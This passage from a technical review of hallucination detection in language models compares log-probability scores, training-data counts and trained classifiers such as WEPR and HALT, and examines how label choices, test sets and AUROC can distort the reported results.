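One line of code that looks for "Q:" would catch these outputs without an index of 1.3 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues don't report accuracy with the "Q:" outputs removed. If the 7B model produced many of them and the 3B model few, this could explain both why log-probability did so badly with the 7B model on NQ-Open and why the counts helped only there. That is a guess, but it would be easy to check.

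Feature selection could also have inflated the results. Zhang and colleagues picked the best counts by AUROC and don't mention setting aside separate data to do this. If they used the test answers, the accuracies with counts are somewhat too high, most of all on the smallest dataset.

### TriviaQA and NQ-Open differ more than TriviaQA and CoQA

The single cut-off on generation log-probability is the cleanest part of the experiment, since it involves no selection and only one learned number. Its results give little support to a simple division between open-domain and extractive questions, because accuracy on CoQA was in every case between accuracy on the two open-domain datasets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open. Under exact match, accuracy on TriviaQA was 12 points higher than on NQ-Open but only 6.5 points higher than on CoQA. Under word overlap, those gaps were 22 and 8 points with the 7B model and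 14 and 6 with the 3B model.

So the presence of a passage did not predict how well log-probability would work. The "Q:" outputs may partly explain why the NQ-Open result was so poor, and the small exact-match sample makes one of the three comparisons unreliable. But all three comparisons give the same order, and Lin and colleagues' results for semantic entropy also varied a good deal between TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

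The balanced classes make these accuracies easier to compare, since a detector can't score well just because a dataset has few wrong answers. They also make the task artificial. If a model is right 90% of the time, a detector that is 75% accurate on both right and wrong answers flags three right answers for every wrong one.

### What the prompt score may have measured

The result for prompt log-probability on CoQA is harder to interpret because it's unclear whether the measure covers only the question being tested. Zhang and colleagues used only that question when they counted sequences, but their formula for prompt log-probability averages over "the prompt", and they don't describe a similar restriction. The code's documentation doesn't make this clear either.

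If the average covered everything before the answer, the score on CoQA depended mostly on the passage. The question's own probability could then still be useful in extractive question answering, even if the score had no link to correctness.

The counts don't have this ambiguity, because they cover only the question. They too had no measurable link to correctness on CoQA. This makes sense, because the answer is in the passage, so the model doesn't need to have seen the topic before. A question like "Who?" also has the same count whatever the passage is about.

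### Common answers on CoQA

One count did work well on CoQA. Under exact match, answers that appeared more often in the training corpus were much more likely to be right. This is surprising because the passage determines the right answer. In the story about Jessica's visitors, "Three" is correct because three people are coming, regardless of how often "three" appears in the corpus.

The correlation was noticeably weaker when Zhang and colleagues labelled the same kind of answers by word overlap, which suggests that the count partly predicted the label rather than faithfulness. Answer length could explain this, because short strings appear in a corpus far more often than long ones and short answers are more likely to match a reference exactly. Zhang and colleagues don't control for length, so this explanation is untested, but their finding is weak evidence that familiar answers are more faithful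 to a passage.

### Counting facts instead of strings

Exact counts also miss a lot of relevant text because it is worded differently. In NQ-Open questions, 44% of five-token sequences never appear in the corpus, and neither do 55% of GPT-4o's key phrases. One missing phrase is "completion of tower of london", although the corpus surely contains pages about the building of the Tower.

*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts all linked mentions of each subject under any name, and separately counts the mentions under the name used in the question. A question about "NYC" can have a low count for the name and a very high one for the city.

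*QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts entities instead of arbitrary token sequences and also checks whether they appear together. It uses OLMo 2, another family of models with public training data, and an index of about 4 trillion tokens. If the entities in the question are rare, the system fetches documents before answering. It then splits each sentence the model writes into simple claims, such as who directed a film, and searches the index for passages of about 1,000 tokens that mention both entities. If it finds none, it fetches documents about the claim and has the model rewrite the sentence.

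In one example from Min and colleagues, the model had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. Without documents, it named the wrong director. A method based on token entropy flagged the mother's name but treated the director's name as certain, so it searched for the wrong person. Min and colleagues' system fetched documents at the start because the film's title was rare, and this gave the right director, Xawery Żuławski. The model then invented a mother, Anna Żuławski. The two names never appear together in the corpus, so the system searched again and found the right answer.

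On 1,000 questions that require combining several facts, their system was right 32.7% of the time with the 7B model, compared with 22.9% for a method that fetches documents when token probabilities are low. Some of that difference may come from how the systems write their search queries rather than from the counts. Min and colleagues leave the model's guess out of the query, whereas the other method can search for a name the model has just made up.

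Their approach doesn't require access to the answering model's own training data. With the same OLMo 2 index, it raised GPT-5-chat's accuracy on these questions from 50.1% to 59.7%. This may work because questions with many relevant documents in one corpus tend to have many in others. When Kandpal and colleagues ranked TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five corpora, the rank correlations between corpora were 0.87 to 0.97.

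Min and colleagues also examined sentences that GPT-5.2 had marked as hallucinated in their system's wrong answers. The check for entities that never appear together flagged 52% of these sentences on one dataset and 47% on the other. In most of the cases it missed, the two entities did appear together in the corpus, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them, such as naming an actor in a film as its director. Adding a search for the claim's exact wording raised the detection rates to 81% and 77% but increased the number of document searches by 39% to 51%. Many true claims never appear in exactly the words a model chooses, and Min and colleagues don't report how many correct sentences the stricter check flagged.

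## Detectors trained on log-probabilities

A formula such as the mean log-probability combines the tokens in the same way for every model and task. A four-token answer with a log-probability of −0.5 at every token has the same mean as one with −0.02 at three tokens and −1.94 at the fourth. If answers with one sharp dip are wrong more often, a classifier trained on labelled answers can learn that pattern. Zhang and colleagues' decision trees were such classifiers, but their inputs were only averages and counts. The detectors below receive more detail, in some cases twenty log-probabilities for every token. The risk is that a classifier learns something peculiar to its training data, such as the style of one dataset's wrong answers.

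### From logged probabilities to a flagged answer

The steps are much the same for all these detectors:

1. While the model writes an answer, the software records the log-probability of each token and of its likeliest alternatives.
2. A script turns these numbers into features, such as the lowest probability or the average entropy.
3. People or a judging model label a set of answers right or wrong.
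4. The classifier learns weights that turn the features into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The developers choose a cut-off, ideally on labelled answers that the classifier hasn't seen.
6. For each new answer, the system computes the features and the score, and flags the answer if its score is on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Only the third step takes much computation. Moslonka and Garnier report that their detector takes about 80 microseconds per answer once the log-probabilities are available. They also note that common inference software returns log-probabilities at a temperature of 1, whatever temperature it uses to pick the tokens. A lower temperature therefore changes which answers the model writes, but not how the software calculates the features.

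### Two early classifiers

Quevedo, Rivas and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Model Generation*, used a logistic regression or a small neural network to classify each text from four numbers. The first two are the lowest and the average token probability. The other two are the largest gap, at any position, between the probabilities of the most likely token and the token in the text, and the smallest gap, at any position, between those of the most and least likely tokens in the vocabulary. The probabilities usually came from a second model that read the text, not from the model that wrote it.

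The classifier was tested on HaluEval, which pairs each of 10,000 questions with a right answer and a hallucinated one. After training on a tenth of the data, it was 95% accurate with probabilities from BART, an older and fairly small model, and 73% accurate with those from the much larger LLaMA-2 Chat 7B. ChatGPT was right 63% of the time when asked to judge answers from the same benchmark.

But when Quevedo and colleagues removed the question, accuracy with BART was just as high, at 96%, so the classifier can hardly have relied on whether the answer fit the question. More likely, it learned to recognize differences in wording between HaluEval's hallucinated and correct answers. Adding the source passage had no consistent effect. It raised accuracy by six points with GPT-2 and lowered it by five with Gemma 7B.

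Snyder and colleagues avoided this problem by using the models' own answers. Their classifier for first-token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.65 across six models and four sets of questions, all answered from memory. The entropy of the same distributions differed only slightly and inconsistently between right and wrong answers, so the classifier was using information that entropy doesn't capture.

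It did so even though 96% of the answers began with a line break, whose probability contains little information about a fact. The probabilities of the thousands of other possible first tokens may be more informative.

### Weighting entropy by rank

Moslonka and Garnier start from a formula that requires no training, which they call the entropy production rate. It is the mean token entropy over an answer's $T$ tokens, calculated from only the $K$ most probable candidates at each position. The $k$-th most probable candidate at position $t$, with probability $p_{t,k}$, contributes $s_{t,k} = -p_{t,k} \log_2 p_{t,k}$ to the entropy at that position.

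Very different token distributions can have nearly the same entropy. A distribution split evenly between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit. One that gives a single token a probability of 0.86 and seven others 0.02 each has an entropy of 0.98 bits, even though the first token is far more likely than the rest.

The trained version gives each rank its own weight. It also uses the largest contribution of each rank anywhere in the answer, so that one moment of doubt can count even in a long, otherwise confident answer:

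$$\mathrm{WEPR} = \beta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \beta_k \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{t,k}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \gamma_k \max_t s_{t,k}.$$

Logistic regression finds the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ from labelled answers. With 15 log-probabilities per token, there are only 31 weights, so a few hundred or a few thousand labelled answers should be enough.

Moslonka and Garnier tested four instruction-tuned models with 8 to 24 billion parameters on TriviaQA. Another model labelled the answers, and its labels matched human labels on 95.7% of a sample of 1,333. The untrained score had an average AUROC of 0.774 and the trained one 0.843. Quevedo and colleagues' detector, retrained on the same data, reached 0.819, far below the near-perfect separation on HaluEval. SelfCheckGPT, which samples further answers and checks whether they agree with the first, reached 0.754 with ten samples.

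The trained score needs only a few log-probabilities per token. With Falcon3 10B, its AUROC stopped improving at about eight to ten. This makes sense because, in a test with Mistral Small, the ten most likely tokens typically held more than 99.99% of the probability.

Like other entropy scores, it sometimes flags uncertainty about wording, especially at the start of an answer, and it is unlikely to catch errors the model makes with high confidence.

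### Reading the log-probabilities as a sequence

The rank weights ignore the order of the tokens. Shapiro, Taneja and Goel (2026), in *HALT*, treat the log-probabilities as a time series instead, like a sensor reading that changes as the answer unfolds. At each position their detector receives the log-probabilities of the written token and its 19 likeliest alternatives, plus five features computed from them:

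- the average of the 20 log-probabilities
- the rank of the written token
- the entropy of the 20 candidates
- the entropy of the candidates without the written token
- the change since the previous token in how undecided the model was about the token it wrote.

A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes these 25 numbers token by token, updating an internal memory at each step. It processes the answer in both directions because later tokens can cast doubt on a name that first looked reliable. It then averages its output over the 15% of positions where that output is strongest and converts the average into a probability of hallucination.

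To train and test HALT, Shapiro and colleagues combined four existing collections into a benchmark, HUB, with ten clusters of tasks. They trained the detector on about 60,000 responses from four clusters: chat, question answering, summarization and turning data into text. They used the other six, which cover reasoning, code and world knowledge, only to choose settings and run the final test. Other models and people wrote the responses, so the researchers computed the log-probabilities by running each response through Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen 2.5 7B.

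The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong responses. LettuceDetect is a text classifier with about 150 million parameters that other researchers trained on RAGTruth. The second text classifier is the same type, but Shapiro and colleagues trained it on the responses used to train HALT.

| Detector | Question answering | All responses pooled | Average over clusters |
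|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.283 | 0.340 | 0.341 |
| LettuceDetect | 0.773 | 0.640 | 0.485 |
| Text classifier, same training data | 0.710 | 0.619 | 0.559 |
| HALT with Llama 3.1 8B | 0.741 | 0.670 | 0.630 |
| HALT with Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.688 | 0.627 | 0.556 |

Macro-F1 exaggerates how far perplexity falls behind HALT. On the question-answering cluster, where 29% of the responses are wrong, calling every response right would score 0.41. Perplexity scores even lower because the same cut-off was used for all ten clusters. On RAGTruth, Shapiro and colleagues also report AUROC, which needs no cut-off. Perplexity reached 0.630 and HALT 0.707, a gap about one-fifth the size of the macro-F1 gap on the same data.

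The evidence that log-probabilities work better than the text itself is also weaker than it looks from the Llama result. On question answering, HALT's lead over the text classifier trained on the same data was 0.03, within the margin of error. Averaged over the clusters, HALT led by 0.07 with Llama but was level with the text classifier with Qwen. On the algorithmic reasoning cluster, HALT scored 0.768 with Llama and 0.327 with Qwen, compared with 0.431 for the text classifier. Shapiro and colleagues tuned the network mainly on Llama, which may explain some of the difference between the two models.

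The order of the tokens seems to matter on this benchmark. The best classifier that received only summary statistics for each response reached 0.430 on the pooled data. The recurrent network reached 0.593 with just the written tokens' log-probabilities and 0.670 with those of all 20 candidates. Length doesn't explain the result, because length alone had an AUROC of only 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT. But even the question-answering responses averaged 72 words. An answer of two or three tokens has little order to learn from, and Moslonka and Garnier's detector did well on TriviaQA without using token order.

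Shapiro and colleagues also tested HALT on answers that Llama 3.1 8B had written itself, using datasets that HALT had not been trained on. The AUROC was 0.90 on SQuAD but only 0.65 on CoQA, although both supply a passage. It was also 0.65 on HotpotQA. They took the competing methods' figures from other papers and did not include perplexity in this test.

### What a detector loses on new data

Moslonka and Garnier trained only on TriviaQA, then applied the same weights to WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, and to questions about a company's annual report. The table shows their AUROCs, averaged over the four models.

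| Detector | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Annual report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy production rate, untrained | 0.774 | 0.653 | 0.820 |
| Entropy production rate, trained | 0.843 | 0.693 | 0.869 |
| Quevedo and colleagues' features, trained | 0.819 | 0.675 | 0.846 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 0.754 | 0.641 | 0.694 |

The trained score performed 0.150 worse on WebQuestions and the untrained score 0.121 worse, so most of the drop comes from WebQuestions being harder for any such detector. Imperfect transfer accounts for the rest, reducing the benefit of training from 0.069 to 0.040.

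The annual report test comes closest here to moving a detector from open-domain to passage-based questions. The AUROC rose to 0.869, but the detector was no longer separating right answers from wrong ones. The models answered 50 questions about an 81-page report, once with the relevant pages and once without, and the detector had to identify the answers given without them. This is a fairly easy task because, as Soudani and colleagues found, a relevant document tends to lower measured uncertainty. The result suggests that a detector trained on trivia can detect when a search has failed to find the right page, but it provides no evidence that the detector can catch a model misreading that page.

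None of these studies trains a detector on answers from memory and then tests it on answers that misread a source passage. Such a detector may well do poorly, because in some of Ansari and Agrahari's tests, unsupported answers had lower perplexity than supported ones. A classifier that had learned to associate low perplexity with correct answers would rate those unsupported answers as more reliable than the supported ones.

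LOS-Net, an earlier detector that applies a different kind of network to the top log-probabilities, also did worse when trained on one dataset and tested on another. In results quoted by Shapiro and colleagues, its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69 after training on that dataset and 0.635 to 0.67 after training on others. On questions about films, it fell from 0.77 to between 0.67 and 0.75. The transferred versions also received up to 1,000 log-probabilities per token, compared with 50 for those trained and tested on the same dataset, so the loss from changing datasets alone could be larger.

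A detector's performance falls further when it is applied to a different language model. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the HALT detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities to Qwen's, its pooled macro-F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. In the other direction, it fell from 0.627 to 0.51. Random guessing in proportion to the two classes scores 0.507. The detector probably transfers poorly because a log-probability of −1 is stronger evidence of hallucination in one model than in another.

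Training a new detector takes 10 to 25 minutes on one GPU. Shapiro and colleagues successfully trained detectors for eight models with 360 million to 70 billion parameters, using the same responses and labels for all of them. A detector for a model's own answers would usually also need new labels, since each model makes different mistakes.

### Log-probabilities against other kinds of access

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same answers and labels for every detector. Its results can be split into question answering with and without source material. The table averages AUROC over the four models it tested in full (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B). TriviaQA came without documents, and the other three datasets in the table supplied source material.

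| Detector | What it uses | TriviaQA | SQuAD v2 | CoQA | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Entropy over five samples | Token probabilities | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | Token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, five samples | Text | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Confidence stated by the model | Text | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
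| Model judges its own answer | Probability of its verdict | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MIND | Hidden states | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Perplexity's detection score was 0.13 or 0.14 lower on each dataset with source material than on TriviaQA. SelfCheckGPT's score dropped more, which fits the earlier evidence that a passage can lead a model to repeat the same mistake. SAPLMA and MIND, which train a small network on the answering model's hidden states, lost little on SQuAD v2 but about as much as perplexity on CoQA and RAGTruth. Their advantage over perplexity was therefore large on SQuAD v2 (0.16 for SAPLMA) and about 0.05 on the other three datasets.

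Unlike the original SQuAD, SQuAD v2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer, which probably matters here. A model that answers them anyway may assign its answer a high probability, as with Old Trafford's opening date, but its hidden states may still contain signs that the passage didn't fit the question. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern on this dataset, with 0.68 for perplexity and 0.82 for SAPLMA, so the problem is not limited to small models.

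HotpotQA also supplies source material, but Qwen3 8B's results there are too unreliable to average. All of the model's AUROCs on HotpotQA are multiples of 1/128, which would happen if the test contained only 64 pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues trained the hidden-state detectors on labelled answers from the same dataset as the test, whereas perplexity involved no training, so some of the gap may come from the labels rather than from access to hidden states. They also used the test answers to choose the direction of each score, and none of the reported AUROCs is below 0.5. This would hide reversals like those Ansari and Agrahari found, and it inflates the AUROCs of the weakest scores.

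Their benchmark doesn't include HALT or the trained entropy score, so it doesn't show how much hidden states add to a trained log-probability detector. Snyder and colleagues' older experiment is a fairer comparison because it gave the same type of classifier either the first token's probabilities or the network's internal activations. Across the same 24 combinations of model and dataset, the classifier averaged 0.65 with the probabilities and 0.73 with the activations. However, all the questions were open-domain.

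White-box access does not guarantee better detection. ICR Probe, which uses both hidden states and attention, averaged only 0.63 on TriviaQA in Li and colleagues' tests, far below perplexity. An earlier trained probe, from Farquhar and colleagues, did no better than naive entropy.

With Llama 3.1 8B, HALT reached 0.65 on CoQA, while plain perplexity reached 0.78 in Li and colleagues' tests. On SQuAD, HALT reached 0.90 and perplexity 0.76. Neither gap is reliable, because the studies used different answers and labels, and Li and colleagues used the second version of SQuAD. But it is quite possible that a detector trained on other datasets does worse on some datasets than a formula that needs no training.

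### Judging models and combined scores

Asking a model to judge its own answer was no better than perplexity on TriviaQA, better on SQuAD v2 and CoQA, and worse on RAGTruth. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, checking 100 answers this way took 174 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for perplexity and 444 for semantic entropy.

Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) reported less favourable results for models used as judges in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*. They tested Gemini 1.0 Pro on 1,000 questions each from NQ-Open and PopQA, without source passages. The table gives the F1 score of the best method of each type, which measures how well the method identifies correct answers.

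| Type of method | NQ-Open | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Judging model | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Weighted combination | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The lowest token probability was the best probability score on both datasets, and on NQ-Open it nearly matched methods that compared the answer with 15 further samples. The judges could reply only "correct", "incorrect" or "not sure", so they could give only three scores. Li and colleagues' benchmark used newer models, and its score could also draw on the probability of the model's verdict, which allows a much finer ranking.

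The combination was a weighted average of all the scores, with weights fitted to labelled answers. It did no better than the best sampling method on NQ-Open and did worse on PopQA. Among the four other benchmarks, it beat the best single method only on GSM8K. Bouchard and Chauhan also combined the scores by logistic regression, but most of the individual scores did better alone.

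## Audits of how detection is measured

If the labels used to test a detector mark right answers wrong, they can make a good detection score look poor or a poor one look good. Several groups of researchers have examined how much the labels, the test sets and the AUROC metric affect the results, and their findings make some of the rankings above less certain.

### How one answer gets different labels

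In an example from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference answer is "1813", so exact match marks the response wrong. ROUGE-L does too, because only one of the response's twelve words matches the reference, which gives a score of 0.15, below the common cut-off of 0.3. A judging model should accept the response because it gives the right year.

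ROUGE-L can also score a wrong answer as correct. If the reference is "24 episodes" and the model writes "23 episodes", half the words match and the score is 0.5. Exact match and a competent judge would both mark the answer wrong.

Ielanskyi and colleagues found that widely used code for ROUGE-2, which counts matching pairs of words, returns zero whenever the answer or the reference has only one word. The code for BLEU, another overlap measure, returns zero when either has fewer than four words. Most reference answers in the datasets they examined have one or two words, so a perfect answer can easily score zero.

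Overlap labels work better when the model answers briefly. Kuhn and colleagues checked their ROUGE-L labels by hand and found that 96% were right on TriviaQA and 89% on CoQA. Their TriviaQA prompt contained ten worked examples with very short answers. Without worked examples, Mistral 7B often wrote more than it needed to, and *The Illusion of Progress* reports that its accuracy on NQ-Open was 39.0% when another model judged the answers but only 7.8% when they were scored with ROUGE-L.

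### Labels that reorder the detectors

Ielanskyi and colleagues kept the answers and uncertainty scores fixed, changed the correctness labels, and ranked the detectors again. On CoQA and SQuAD, labels from judging models produced a substantially different ranking from those of most word-overlap rules. Kuhn and colleagues' results also suggest that CoQA is more sensitive than TriviaQA to the choice of label. When they replaced ROUGE-L with exact match, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.77 to 0.67 on CoQA but stayed at 0.83 on TriviaQA.

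To see how far someone could exploit this, Ielanskyi and colleagues looked for the label that most favoured each detector. The table gives the share of question-answering tests in which a detector ranked in the top three of 14, first with results averaged over several judging models and then with the most favourable label.

| Detector | Averaged judges | Most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token log-probability | 0.125 | 0.500 |
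| Perplexity | 0.125 | 0.444 |
| G-NLL | 0.375 | 0.688 |
| Answer length alone | 0.312 | 0.562 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.125 | 0.333 |
| TokenSAR | 0.062 | 0.062 |

The three biggest gains were all for scores computed from the log-probabilities of a single answer. The last column uses each detector's best label, so its values don't form a single ranking. They show how much a researcher could improve a method's standing by changing only the label, which could happen by accident if the researcher picked a label for convenience.

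### Random label errors

Suppose a judge makes random mistakes and flips each label with probability *p*. Ielanskyi and colleagues show that, if right and wrong answers are equally common,

$$\text{measured AUROC} = (1-2p)\times\text{true AUROC} + p.$$

With 10% of the labels flipped, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74. AUROC compares pairs of answers, one labelled right and one labelled wrong. Both labels are correct in 81% of the pairs, and the detector orders 80% of those correctly. In 18% of the pairs one label is wrong, so the two answers are either both right or both wrong, and the detector has a 50% chance of matching the labelled order. In the last 1% both labels are wrong, so the detector is scored as correct only when it misorders the pair, which happens 20% of the time. The total is 0.648 + 0.09 + 0.002, or 0.74.

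The damage is greater when wrong answers are rare. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, derive a formula that doesn't assume equal numbers. If *a* is the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and *b* is the share of answers labelled wrong that really are wrong, it simplifies to

$$\text{measured AUROC} - 0.5 = (a+b-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5).$$

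At the error rate Kuhn and colleagues report on CoQA, 177 of 1,000 answers are wrong. Flipping 10% of the labels leaves about 159 of these labelled wrong and adds about 82 right answers to them, so *b*, the share of "wrong" labels that are correct, is only 0.66. The same share for "right" labels, *a*, is 0.98, and a true AUROC of 0.80 would be measured as 0.69.

A detector could therefore be equally good with and without a passage but look worse with one, because the passage makes wrong answers rarer. This may explain some of the gap that Kuhn and colleagues found between CoQA and TriviaQA, although real labelling errors are unlikely to be purely random.

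Random labelling errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so with enough test questions the ranking of detectors stays the same. Systematic errors can change the ranking no matter how many questions are collected. According to Ielanskyi and colleagues' analysis, the effect on a detector depends on how many answers are mislabelled and how differently the detector ranks them compared with the other answers.

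### When the score and the label both depend on length

Length can cause this kind of systematic error. Extra words lower both an answer's summed log-probability and its ROUGE-L score, so the detector can get credit for catching an error in a long answer that is actually correct. Here is an invented example with four answers:

| Answer | Tokens | Sum of log-probabilities | Mean | Truth | Overlap label |
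|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short phrase | 2 | −0.3 | −0.15 | Right | Right |
| Short phrase | 2 | −0.4 | −0.20 | Right | Right |
| Full sentence | 15 | −1.5 | −0.10 | Right | Wrong |
| Short phrase | 2 | −1.0 | −0.50 | Wrong | Wrong |

With the true labels, the mean has an AUROC of 1 and the sum has 0.67, because the sum ranks the correct sentence below the wrong phrase. The overlap labels get one sentence wrong, and that alone raises the sum's AUROC to 1 and lowers the mean's to 0.5.

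Santilli and colleagues looked for this effect using eight uncertainty methods, seven ways of labelling answers, four models of about 7 billion parameters and four datasets. The models answered in one brief sentence, with a passage for SQuAD and from memory for TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The summed score and answer length alone did well when labels were based on word overlap or embeddings (numerical representations of meaning). When models judged the answers, length ranked last. Entropies computed from whole-answer probabilities can have the same bias. The rankings of perplexity and trained probes also varied widely with the labelling method.

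To find out which labels to trust, they had four people rate each of 450 answers to the three sets of questions without passages. The labels that agreed best with the human ratings came from Qwen2.5 72B's verdicts and from AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check whether one text supports another. ROUGE-L agreed much less, and its agreement depended heavily on the cut-off, which ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 in the papers they reviewed. A version of ROUGE-L that ignores the length of the answer did better, but a model can raise its score by listing several candidate answers.

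This makes the summed score's lead in Nguyen and colleagues' word-overlap experiments less certain. Vashurin and colleagues' benchmark used AlignScore, so its finding that sequence probability did well on CoQA is less likely to be affected. Aichberger and colleagues also tested G-NLL using a model as the judge, and G-NLL still had a small lead on average.

### Results under a judging model

*The Illusion of Progress* compares labels from ROUGE-L with labels from GPT-4o mini. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were prompted to answer as briefly as possible, and they answered all the questions from memory, including those from SQuAD. Each cell gives the AUROC with ROUGE-L labels, then with GPT-4o mini labels.

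| Model | Score | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Perplexity | 0.71 / 0.70 | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.79 |
| Llama | Semantic entropy | 0.78 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.77 / 0.83 |
| Llama | Answer length | 0.83 / 0.62 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 0.85 / 0.58 | 0.52 / 0.50 | 0.84 / 0.63 |
| Mistral | Semantic entropy | 0.84 / 0.73 | 0.78 / 0.70 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
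| Mistral | Answer length | 0.93 / 0.63 | 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.67 |

Answer length alone beat both uncertainty scores in five of the six tests under ROUGE-L, but it never beat semantic entropy under the judge. In a separate test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which adds no information, and the AUROC under ROUGE-L on NQ-Open rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% drop in performance for Mistral's perplexity on NQ-Open, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower number, and relative to the starting value the drop is 31%. Llama's perplexity performed about as well as before on NQ-Open and better on TriviaQA, so the figure doesn't describe perplexity in general.

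It is also quite possible that the 0.852 comes from low perplexity predicting a "wrong" label, the reverse of how anyone would use perplexity as a detector. None of the AUROCs in the paper is below 0.5, even for scores that barely work, which suggests that the researchers chose the direction of each score after seeing the labels. Mistral's longer answers tended to have lower perplexity (a correlation of −0.42), and ROUGE-L tends to mark long answers wrong.

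Length still helped somewhat to predict hallucinations when the judge labeled the answers, unlike in Santilli and colleagues' experiment. Refusals may be part of the reason. The paper counts them as hallucinations, and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is longer than most names or dates. When the prompt included worked examples, Llama's refusals rose from 139 to 692 on NQ-Open and from 447 to 924 on SQuAD, and the AUROC of length rose by about 0.07 on both datasets. On TriviaQA, where refusals stayed rare, the AUROC of length fell.

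### Averaging over several judges

A judging model makes mistakes too, and its verdict can change with the prompt or from one run to the next. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend using several judging models and prompts, computing the AUROC separately with each set of labels, and averaging. With a single judge, the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC reached 0.04, as large as many of the differences between detectors. Using four judges roughly halved the spread, and going beyond about ten reduced it little further. All the judging for their experiments cost about $40.

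Averaging across judges reduces random errors and individual judges' quirks, but it can't remove a mistake that all the judges share. One source of shared mistakes is the reference answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which their judges disagreed most and found obvious problems with the majority. One asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are types of, and its only reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". Another asks who became Prime Minister of Canada "in November last year". An answer to such a question can be marked wrong without being a hallucination.

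Judges can also introduce a new shared bias. Santilli and colleagues warn that if the same model labels the answers and supplies the uncertainty score, its errors in the two roles may be correlated, which would make the score look better than it is.

### Test sets that measure something else

Some test sets contain clues unrelated to a model's uncertainty. In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) examined six test sets and found that four put ready-made right and wrong answers in the prompt. On HaluEval, a score that compared only the wording of the answers, without using a language model, had an AUROC of 0.98. This supports the suspicion that Quevedo and colleagues' classifier had only learned to recognize differences in wording.

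Hussain and Kantarcioglu also tested 22 detectors on RAGTruth, where the answers come from retrieval systems. All of them, including one trained on token log-probabilities, had AUROCs between 0.43 and 0.57. They conclude that the problem is unsolved, but they held out only 100 of their 500 examples for testing, which leaves a margin of error of roughly ±0.12 around an AUROC of 0.5. Li and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.69 for perplexity on RAGTruth, so a modest signal probably exists.

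A separate problem is whether to count "I don't know" as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reviewed 91 papers and found that only 35% define a hallucination as a confident or plausible error. They propose dividing incorrect answers into three groups by asking the same question in many ways. If the model answers any version correctly, the error is a "semantic illusion". If it answers none correctly but at least one response expresses uncertainty, the error is "expressed uncertainty". They call the remaining errors "confabulations", but Farquhar and colleagues use that word to mean nearly the opposite, so "persistent errors" is a clearer name.

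Adding one instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know" reduced persistent errors from 36% to 4% of incorrect answers. On average, seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors and 31% of the cases of expressed uncertainty. The paper concludes that such detectors mostly detect expressed uncertainty, not hallucination.

That conclusion goes too far, because the detectors were given only the original question, whereas the grouping depends on every version of it. "Expressed uncertainty" can therefore include a wrong answer that the model first stated outright and would have withdrawn only if invited to, and flagging such an answer is a success. The experiment does suggest that the errors a model never withdraws are the hardest to catch, though the results varied a lot between detectors and none of the seven was a plain log-probability score.

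### What AUROC hides

Even with perfect labels, AUROC doesn't measure how often a flagged answer is wrong. Suppose a detector flags 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. The table applies this detector to 1,000 answers at the error rates in Kuhn and colleagues' experiments.

| | TriviaQA, no passage | CoQA, with passage |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 494 | 177 |
| Wrong answers flagged | 346 | 124 |
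| Right answers flagged | 101 | 165 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 77% | 43% |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 27% | 7% |

The detector separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns, but most of its alarms on CoQA are false because there are so many more right answers to flag by mistake. The problem is worse with newer models. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 94% of SQuAD questions correctly, and at that rate only 18% of the alarms would be correct. Only about 2% of the unflagged answers would be wrong.

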